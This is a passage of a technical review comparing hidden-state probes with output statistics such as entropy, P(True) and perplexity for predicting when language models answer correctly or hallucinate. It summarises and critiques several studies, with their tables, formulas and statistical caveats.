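The original models may have been responding to whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the negation. Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements without a "not" and applied it to the negated ones. In both original models it ranked them in the wrong order, which fits this explanation. He didn't test whether the answers followed the probe's direction statement by statement, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Either way, a probe could be perfect while the answers had an AUROC of 0.27, so the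 output weights were using the wrong direction. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3, judged the same statements perfectly even before that training, so the kind of failure depends on the model as well as the task.

On a rival account, misalignment is the general case. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. In the later layers, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. The probe for the correct option was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but at most 0.2 points more accurate on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

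However, an advantage in accuracy can come from bad thresholds as well as bad directions. On another benchmark in their study, "undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A fixed bias against that option would produce this pattern. Deciding between the two explanations would require correcting the bias of each option first and then measuring how much of the probe's advantage remains, as Villuri and colleagues recommend for all such claims.

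### When the model writes its own conclusion

In all these tests, the model judges a statement that someone else supplied. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusion themselves. This is closer to ordinary use, and it makes the model's own success the thing being predicted. Probes on the hidden states again seemed to work, reaching an AUROC of 0.856 on unfamiliar material when the labels were based on matching keywords. But a classifier that used only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, reached 0.870.

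The keyword labels were unreliable. They marked 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, while two strong language models acting as judges accepted only 5.5% under a strict standard. Because these labels depend on an answer's wording, any probe sensitive to wording will seem to predict correctness. With the judges' labels, the visible features outperformed the probes by a wider margin. For the 4B model, the features scored 0.947 under the strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes, and combining the two did not improve prediction.

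The reason is that these models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone can see without a probe. Probing before the model writes anything avoids this problem. On unfamiliar material, though, simple measures again predicted success better than every probe at that point. The researchers used four measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt.

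## Factual questions and the gap between internal and output scores

When a question asks for a name or a date, a wrong answer usually looks as complete as a right one, so length and format are less useful for predicting correctness than they were when models wrote out logical conclusions. Much of the evidence that models contain more information than their outputs show comes from these questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced two scores that later studies still use. They tested the scores on Anthropic's own models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

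### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) predicts whether a given answer is correct. The model first answers a question, then receives a new prompt that contains the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". It is an output statistic, but it depends less on wording than the probability of the answer does, because it measures the probability of a verdict. Two paraphrases of an answer can both have a high P(True) even though they split the answer's probability between them.

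P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. On tasks with short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them.

P(IK) predicts the rate of success on a question before any answer exists. For each training question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers and scored them. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". For a prediction $q$, the total loss on these 30 copies is

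$$-20\log q - 10\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 20/30$. Training therefore pulls P(IK) towards the share of right answers. A high share doesn't always require knowledge, though. A model that names a random number when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four.

An extra output unit computes P(IK) from the hidden state at the last token of the question. This resembles a linear probe, but the training also changed the rest of the model's weights, so the hidden states differ from those of the original model. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864, though it did worse on most kinds of task it had not been trained on. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained helpful information. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when the researchers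 put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question.

In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate known from unknown questions with simpler statistics. One was the model's average loss per token on its greedy answer, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. It had some success on both trivia and code. They avoided the total loss because harder programming tasks need longer programs, so the total would partly measure length. Another was the entropy of whole answers, which they estimated from 200 samples per question:

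$$H(A \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\bigl[-\log P(A \mid x)\bigr]$$

On trivia questions, this entropy was lower when the model could answer correctly. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, it became a worse predictor of success as models grew, because larger models solved more of the tasks, often in several ways. A model that divides its probability equally among four correct programs has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the same as a model that divides it equally among four names when only one is right. A third statistic, the average loss on 30 sampled answers placed together in one prompt, also became a worse predictor on code as models grew.

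These results don't settle whether hidden states predict success better than outputs, because P(IK) involved training the whole model on labels, while the loss and entropy involved no labels or additional training.

### Where in the answer to look

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared probes with output statistics on ten datasets and let the models give answers of any length. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", whether the answer is correct depends mostly on "Hartford". Orgad and colleagues use the term "exact answer tokens" for tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were changed. They found these tokens in open-ended answers by matching the text against the reference answer or having a language model extract them.

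The probes' signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer, and rose somewhat again near the end. The table gives AUROCs for two of the four models. In WinoBias, the model must say which of two people a pronoun refers to, and the grammatically or logically right choice may go against a gender stereotype.

| | Mistral 7B Instruct: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths | Llama 3 8B Instruct: TriviaQA | WinoBias | Maths |
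|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, whole response | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, end of response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

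On trivia questions, moving the probe from the end of Mistral's response to the exact answer raised its AUROC by 0.14. That gain was larger than the lead the probe then had over the best output statistic. For Llama, the probe's lead on trivia was only 0.04. On WinoBias, the probe led by about 0.3 for both models, perhaps because a model that follows a stereotype can be confident and wrong.

The choice of logits makes the outputs look somewhat weaker than they are. A raw logit doesn't show how strong the competing tokens were, whereas a probability does. In the full results for the base version of Mistral 7B, the lowest *probability* in the exact answer reached 0.85 on TriviaQA, while the lowest logit reached 0.80. That was also slightly better than the probe at the end of the response, at 0.83. On the maths problems, the switch from logits to probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84.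 And as in most such comparisons, the probes had labels and the output statistics did not. (Without labels from the same kind of task the probes lost much of their advantage, and rarely beat the logits.)

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. On some groups of questions, including those that Mistral usually got wrong but sometimes got right, accuracy was 30 to 40 percentage points higher than with the usual ways of choosing. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still keep writing a wrong one.

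Part of the gain comes from how the questions were grouped. Where the most common answer is wrong by definition, a majority vote always fails, and any method that sometimes picks another answer will do better. But accuracy also rose on each of the three tasks as a whole, which the grouping can't explain. The experiment lacked a comparison with choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability.

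### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, included that comparison and gave "knowing more than one shows" a precise definition. They take a question $q$, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and form the set $\Omega$ of all pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one wrong answer $\tilde a$. For any function $S$ that scores answers, the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

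$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\bigr]$$

$K$ is nearly an AUROC, except that ties count as failures and all the pairs come from one question. A score that only recognises easy questions gets no credit, because it gives every answer to a question the same value. A badly placed threshold can't lower $K$, so the explanation that fitted the smallest model's logic errors doesn't apply here.

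External scores may use only the model's token probabilities, and internal scores may use anything inside it. A model has hidden knowledge, on this definition, if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than *every* external score, by more than a set margin. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores:

- the probability of the answer
- the same probability normalised for length, which is one divided by the perplexity
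- P(True)

The internal score was a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer.

In one example, they ask Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
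| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs. "Volvo" has a higher probability than three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" has a higher probability than none, so $K$ is 3/8, or 0.375. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and that pair counts as a failure. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its $K$ is 1, even though it gives both correct answers less than a 50% chance of being right.

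In the full study, the candidates for each question were one greedy answer and 1,000 samples. The researchers added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it. A second language model judged which answers were correct. The researchers tested three models trained as assistants (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

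The probe had a higher $K$ than all three external scores for every model and every type of question. P(True) was always the best of the three, and the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher. For example, if P(True) ranked 50% of all pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

The probe's lead over P(True) was small for Llama because Llama's P(True) was good. Its lead over the other two scores was considerably larger, which suggests that Llama could identify many correct answers it had failed to write when asked whether they were correct. Whether that knowledge counts as hidden depends on whether the model may be asked this second question.

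The definition is also stricter than the test. It requires the probe to beat every possible function of the token probabilities. No linear probe on the last layer can do that, because the complete log-probabilities determine the final hidden state. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions and chose its layer by its performance on a development set. They found a large gap between this probe and three external scores, none of which were trained. A trained function of the full output might close some of that gap.

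For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The model might still be able to produce such an answer, since one with a probability of 0.3% will be missing from 1,000 samples about 5% of the time. Luck in the ranking can't explain many of these cases. Questions about spouses had more than 200 different candidate answers on average, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

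As a way to get better answers, the probe helped much less than the 40% suggests:

| How to choose from the 1,000 samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer, for comparison | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added to the pool | 32.0% |

Choosing answers with the probe was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than taking the model's most probable answer. Most of the possible improvement depended on adding a correct answer that the model had not generated, which requires already knowing that answer.

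### Invented names in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, some of them invented. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect the invented ones while the model was still writing. They prompted models for detailed answers full of names, dates and citations, and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each entity with a web search. They labeled every token in an unsupported entity "hallucinated" and scored each entity by the highest probe score among its tokens.

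One of their baselines was semantic entropy, which handles paraphrases by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups. Suppose that out of ten samples, four read "Paris", four read "the city of Paris" and two read "London". Treating the three wordings as different answers gives an entropy of 1.05 nats. Grouping the two Paris wordings gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers the entropy to 0.50 nats.

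They also tested a stronger probe, which adds small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the layers below it. Like P(IK), this probe changes the hidden states it reads. The table gives AUROCs for long answers to the LongFact prompts and short answers to trivia questions.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: long | short | Llama 3.3 70B: long | short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.902 | 0.706 | 0.812 |
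| Token entropy | 0.742 | 0.938 | 0.712 | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.910 | 0.714 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.918 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| LoRA probe | 0.894 | 0.965 | 0.905 | 0.983 |

Token entropy, which needs no training, beat the linear probe on short answers from the 8B model but fell well behind on long answers. This is probably because the model can choose what to mention in a long answer. A model asked for examples of famous chemists may spread its probability over twenty real names. The high entropy then reflects the choice among them, much as it did for programs that solve a task in different ways. A trained probe can learn to ignore this kind of uncertainty. A trained output statistic might learn to ignore some of it too, but Obeso and colleagues didn't include one.

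The labels used by Obeso and colleagues contain errors, which limits how well any predictor can score. When they planted 904 mistakes in rewritten Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The best probes caught only about 70% of the hallucinated entities in long answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which they consider too unreliable for practical use. They also made a model stop and decline to answer whenever a probe score got too high, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

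*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports that an MLP probe does even better on the same kind of data, with an AUROC of 0.953 on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.902 for a linear probe. These figures warrant some caution. Entropy and perplexity score 0.512 and 0.462, far below what Obeso and colleagues found for other models. Each probe's AUROC also matches its accuracy to four decimal places, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

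### Confidently recalled errors

All of these probes separate right answers from wrong ones on average, but that leaves open what they detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the probes mostly detect whether the model is recalling something. A model that has never come across a certain Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". This is a guess, and the hidden states differ from those behind a recalled fact. But a model may also complete the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", because the two names often occur together. In that case the answer is wrong even though the model is recalling a real association.

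To separate these two kinds of error, they put 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They then blocked the model's access to the person's name at later tokens, and measured how far the next-token distribution moved from $p$ to $p'$. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can be written with the entropy $H$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,p') = H\!\left(\frac{p+p'}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(p')}{2}$$

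The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change and ln 2, or 0.69, if all the probability moves to tokens that had none before. A wrong answer was classed as "associated" if its divergence was above the average for right answers, and as "unassociated" if not. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Each AUROC in the table compares right answers with one kind of error.

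| | Llama 3 8B: associated | unassociated | Mistral 7B: associated | unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Output statistics also have trouble distinguishing associated errors from right answers, and the answer's probability doesn't distinguish them at all. Llama assigned its associated errors probabilities as high as those of its right answers, and its output entropy was low for both. Sampling more answers helped a little. For Mistral, agreement among samples did about as well as the best probe, although agreement was tested on fewer questions.

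An overall score can hide this failure. The AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Associated errors were 16% of Llama's errors. The answer's probability scored 0.49 on these and 0.86 on the rest, so it would score about 0.80 overall (0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86), despite doing no better than chance on associated errors. Associated errors are a larger share for well-known people. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about 29% of the errors were associated.

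The rule Cheang and colleagues used to sort errors probably exaggerates the effect. If an answer is very confident because of the person's name, its confidence can fall further when the name is removed. The rule therefore tends to select confident errors, which confidence can't be expected to detect. It also selects for dependence on the name, which is one signal the probes can use. Still, associated errors resembled right answers in ways that the rule did not directly select for, such as the size of the hidden states at the person's name. When the researchers trained Llama to decline questions, it learned to do so for 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

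A later experiment suggests that probes depend on recall more for some answers than for others. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question and checked whether a probe's prediction about the answer changed. It changed for one group of answers, which were mostly correct and tended to concern popular subjects. For the other group, which tended to concern obscure subjects, the prediction stayed the same, even when the model processed the answer without the question. In those cases the probe must be using information from the answer alone, perhaps how plausible it is. On popular subjects, then, probes rely most on the flow of information that Cheang and colleagues found to be equally strong in right answers and associated errors.

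The Volvo example shows that the blind spot isn't total. "BMW" looks like an associated error, since BMW does make something called the B58, and Gemma gave it a probability of 0.761. The probe still ranked it below both correct answers. That probe compared several candidates for one question and read the hidden states after each. Cheang and colleagues judged one answer per question and used only the last layer, apparently at the end of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues had found a weaker signal there than at the answer itself, so a better-placed probe might exceed 0.69.

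Using hidden states would probably not solve the problem of models that repeat the same wrong answer. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise how a model fails on a trivia question, using hidden states from its greedy answer. The probes easily recognised questions on which the model's samples contained more than ten different answers, with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.90 across four models. They were much worse at recognising questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer at least half the time, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.67.

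## Physics and arithmetic problems with trained output statistics

In most of the comparisons on factual questions, the probe was trained on labelled examples and the output statistics were used without training, so some of the probe's lead may have come from the labels. In 2024, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on the output statistics as well, using answers from Gemma 7B, LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B.

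Their classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For questions with written answers, it used 20 output statistics, such as the highest, lowest and average entropy. Ten described the tokens of the question and ten those of the answer. For multiple-choice questions, it used the probabilities of the four options and their entropy. A second forest used the same inputs plus 300 numbers selected from the hidden states of a middle layer. The table gives each forest's AUROC averaged over the three models, and the difference between the two forests is the improvement from adding hidden states.

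| Task | Best untrained output statistic | Trained output statistics | The same plus hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.829 | 0.846 | 0.884 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 0.681 | 0.714 | 0.779 |
| Translation (WMT 2014) | 0.751 | 0.759 | 0.793 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.744 | 0.756 | 0.794 |

Adding hidden states improved the prediction for every combination of model and task, by 0.044 on average. A forest trained on output statistics alone beat the best untrained statistic by only 0.017. These results favour the hidden states, but the forest that used them also had deeper trees, with up to eight levels instead of four. The largest gain, 0.140, was for LLaMA 2's answers about passages. Gemma's hidden states predicted the correctness of those answers even better, so the gain doesn't show that LLaMA 2's hidden states contain special information about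 LLaMA 2. When the researchers trained the forests on passages and tested them on trivia, both of Gemma's forests scored 0.861, while the best untrained statistic scored 0.862.

Liu and colleagues reported these AUROCs without confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller gains would also appear on other questions.

### Confidence that changes with an irrelevant detail

*Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar's study of physics problems, reports both the trained comparison and the intervals. Its prediction target is whether the model's confidence in the right answer drops when an irrelevant detail changes, not whether the model answers correctly.

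One problem was to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and it also gave the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 36 J when the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 m², but the probability it assigned to that answer was 2.8 times lower at 80 m² than at 10 m².

The researchers built 155 such families of four prompts. For each family, an algebra program solved the physical law for the answer and checked that the changing detail did not appear in the solution. (In 15 families the detail was the unit, as in 200 W and 0.2 kW, and the program checked that the conversion was exact.) If $x_0$ is the first prompt, $x_j$ one of the other three and $y^*$ the right answer, a family's sensitivity is the largest drop in log-probability:

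$$S = \max_j \bigl[\log p(y^* \mid x_0) - \log p(y^* \mid x_j)\bigr]$$

A family counts as sensitive if the drop is at least 0.5 nats, which means the probability falls by a factor of about 1.65. The researchers fixed this threshold before training any probe. Of the 140 families they labelled, Qwen was sensitive on 70 and Llama 3.1 8B on 32.

The algebra guarantees that the right answer stays the same, but the label can still be hard to interpret. In one family the right answer is a torque of 6.928 N·m, and the irrelevant detail is the torque of a separate machine. When that torque changed from 3.5 to 6.9, the log-probability of the right answer fell from −45.5 to −55.6. The family counts as highly sensitive because of this drop, but Qwen would practically never write an answer with a log-probability of even −45.5, and all four of its answers were wrong. The value may be low partly because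 the researchers scored the unit as "N\*m" where Qwen wrote "N.m".

Mishra and colleagues trained three classifiers to predict sensitivity before the model answers. The first was a linear probe on the layer-18 hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged over a family's four prompts. The second used the entropy of the next-token distribution, with the same labels. The third used nine measurements, including the entropy, the log-probability of the right answer and the length of the prompt. They tested every predictor on 135 families held out of training, after dropping five because they could not parse Qwen's answers.

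| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error | Sensitive families missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 64.3% |
| Nine measurements | 0.705 | 0.229 | 0.106 | 85.7% |
| Probe | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 71.4% |
| Nine measurements plus hidden state | 0.772 | 0.224 | 0.171 | 71.4% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a sensitive family and 0 for a stable one:

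$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, so none of these predictors is very good. The probe had a better Brier score than entropy despite slightly worse calibration, because the score also depends on how well a predictor separates the two groups. The last column gives the share of sensitive families that each predictor missed at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the stable ones. Entropy did better on this measure, missing 45 of 70 families while the probe missed 50. AUROC weights every pair of a sensitive and a stable family equally, but a user who can tolerate few false alarms only cares about the families with the highest scores.

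Liu and colleagues' results conflict in a similar way. After they converted all scores to probabilities by binning, average entropy had a better Brier score than either forest for all three models on both question-answering datasets, even though both forests had higher AUROCs.

A logistic classifier on a single number, such as entropy, can reverse the ranking but not otherwise change it. If the researchers used this kind of classifier, entropy needed almost no training on the labels to reach its AUROC of 0.727. The more surprising result is then that the probe gained so little from 3,584 numbers and the same labels.

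The probe did much better against weaker baselines, with an AUROC 0.11 higher than that of a classifier trained on the words of the prompt and 0.16 higher than that of one trained on the model's written reasoning. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer *correctly* predicted sensitivity about as well, with an AUROC of 0.766, so the sensitive problems are to some extent the hard ones. After the researchers removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that correctness could explain, its AUROC was still 0.738.

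### What the paired bootstrap can and can't show

The probe's AUROC is 0.033 higher than that of trained entropy. Mishra and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to see how much this difference depends on which families are in the test. They drew 135 families at random from the test's 135, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then computed the difference between the two AUROCs on this sample. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the differences.

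Scoring both predictors on the same sample matters because some samples are easier than others. Suppose that in three samples the probe scores 0.80, 0.70 and 0.76, and entropy scores 0.77, 0.66 and 0.74. Each predictor varies by about 0.10, but the differences are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02. In general, for two AUROCs $A$ and $B$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B)$$

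so the more the two scores rise and fall together, the more precisely one can measure the difference between them. Comparing two separate intervals ignores the covariance.

Even with pairing, the interval runs from −0.074 to +0.141. The data are compatible with no difference, but also with entropy being better by 0.07 or the probe being better by 0.14, and a probe advantage that large would matter a great deal in practice. The probe had the higher AUROC in 72% of the samples. To show that the two predictors are practically equal, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large a difference they would consider negligible, and then find an interval entirely within that margin. Because intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, excluding zero would take about 1,400 families if the lead stayed at 0.033.

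The interval also leaves out some sources of error. Layer 18 was chosen because it did best of 28 layers on the same families, which favours the probe. About 71% of the held-out families closely resembled some family in the training data. When the researchers held out whole areas of physics instead, the probe had an AUROC of 0.750, but shuffling the labels gave an average of 0.734 instead of the expected 0.5 or so. Unless the shuffling affected something other than the sensitivity labels, this is a reason to doubt the procedure.

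The researchers also wrote 15 new families after training a probe, and the probe's AUROC on these was 0.820. But the probe mostly separated the 10 families that varied the unit from the 5 that varied a distracting quantity. This raised its score because eight of the 10 unit families were sensitive, compared with two of the other five. Within the two kinds, the AUROC was only 0.69 and 0.67.

Adding the hidden state to the nine measurements raised their AUROC by 0.067, with an interval from −0.001 to +0.137. This gain overstates the hidden state's contribution, because the nine measurements together did worse than entropy, one of the nine, did alone. With so few families, the other eight probably added more noise than information. The combination of the hidden state and all nine measurements beat entropy alone by 0.045. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) likewise warns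 that leaving out some of the output signals can make the hidden states' contribution look larger while making the complete predictor worse. In that study, hidden states added little on one set of tasks, where the outputs already predicted errors well, but still added information on multiple-choice questions.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Another way to compare predictors is to put them all into one statistical model and measure how much each contributes. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) does this for 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy of the 13 language models tested was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

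The researchers suspected that a model gets a problem in words right when it uses the same internal machinery as for digits. To identify that machinery, they compared each problem $x$ with a version $x'$ in which plus and minus are swapped, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answers to both and measured its preference $M$ for the first answer over the second. For every unit in the model's feed-forward layers, they then estimated how much the preference depends on that unit:

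$$\text{attribution}_i = \bigl(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\bigr)\,\nabla_i M$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\nabla_i M$ is the rate at which the preference changes with it. The 1% of units with the highest average attribution on problems written in digits make up the "numeric circuit". A problem's loading is the sum of its attributions over these units, so it measures how strongly the model uses the numeric circuit for that problem. Computing the loading requires no labels, but it depends on output probabilities as well as internal activations, because the preference is a difference between two log-probabilities.

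For Llama 3.1 8B, de Varda and colleagues compared the loading with four other predictors: the mean log-probability of the answer, the entropy just before the answer, and two linear probes. One probe used the ordinary hidden state and the other used the activations of the feed-forward units. All five went into a linear model of whether the answer was right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$):

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_5 x_5 + \varepsilon$$

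$R^2$ is the share of the variance in $y$ that such a model explains. Dividing it among the predictors is difficult when they overlap. Suppose A alone explains 20% of the variance, B alone explains 15%, and both together explain 25%. If A enters the model first, it gets 20% and B gets the remaining 5%. If B enters first, it gets 15% and A gets 10%. The LMG method, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, averages each predictor's share over all possible orders, of which there are 120 with five predictors. In this example, A gets 15% and B gets 10%.

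In English, entropy accounted for 11.9% of the variance in correctness and the circuit loading for 11.0%. The gap was larger in Spanish (20.4% to 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% to 6.0%). The loading matched or exceeded each of the probes in all three languages, so in Spanish each probe explained at most about a quarter as much variance as entropy. Entropy also outperformed the other three predictors that the researchers compared with the loading, including mean log-probability.

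The probes' apparent defeat is a result about how well they carry over to another format, because they learned from 2,000 problems written in digits and the researchers divided the variance only for problems in words. On problems in digits the probes worked very well, with AUROCs of 0.93 for the hidden state and 0.92 for the feed-forward units. A probe trained on English problems might have done much better in English. The linear model, by contrast, learned how to weight entropy from the answers in each language.

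Overlap between the two probes also lowers their shares. Both used layer 25 at the last token of the prompt, so they probably detected much the same thing, and two identical predictors would each get half the share that one would get alone. The sum of the probes' shares would therefore be a fairer measure of the hidden states' contribution than either share alone, although entropy and mean log-probability presumably overlap as well.

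The answer in words was almost always wrong when the loading was low, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, when it was high. This difference in reliability may be why the loading kept a statistically significant effect in all three languages even when the statistical model included entropy.

### Entropies from every layer

The logit lens gives an entropy for every layer, not just the model's output. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used these entropies to build a predictor somewhere between an output statistic and a probe.

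Each layer $\ell$ adds two vectors to the hidden state: $a^{(\ell)}$ from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m^{(\ell)}$ from the feed-forward part:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

TriLens applies the logit lens separately to $a^{(\ell)}$, $m^{(\ell)}$ and $h^{(\ell)}$ and keeps only the entropy of each resulting distribution. This gives 84 numbers for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5 7B, whereas the hidden state at a single layer has 3,584. A small neural network learns from labelled examples to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues compared TriLens with SAPLMA, an older method that trains a similar network on the full hidden states of selected layers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

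| | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.666 | 0.722 |
| Average output entropy | 0.707 | 0.654 | 0.697 | 0.663 |
| SAPLMA (full hidden states) | 0.772 | 0.716 | 0.793 | 0.788 |
| TriLens | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.869 |

TriLens beat SAPLMA in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA scored 0.830 and TriLens 0.810. The entropies can't contain more information than the vectors they come from, but TriLens covers every layer, and a network with 84 inputs is easier to train than one with thousands. TriLens also did better on unfamiliar data, averaging 0.848 to SAPLMA's 0.678 when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another.

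Some of the lead over SAPLMA doesn't require inner layers. For Llama 3 8B, the entropy at the last layer, which is the entropy of the output, had an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA and 0.864 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.759 and 0.777 for SAPLMA. The averaged output entropy had only 0.593 and 0.666, so how one takes the entropy of the output seems to matter a good deal.

The absolute scores also call for caution. HaluEval supplies both a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question, so a predictor may pick up differences in how the two are written. In *PARALLAX* (2026), a predictor that used only the text of the answers reached 0.98 on HaluEval, higher than TriLens's score. TriLens's results also vary between runs. The same features and type of network averaged 0.909 over all 12 combinations in the main comparison but 0.869 in a set of control experiments. Both averages are well above SAPLMA's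 0.767.

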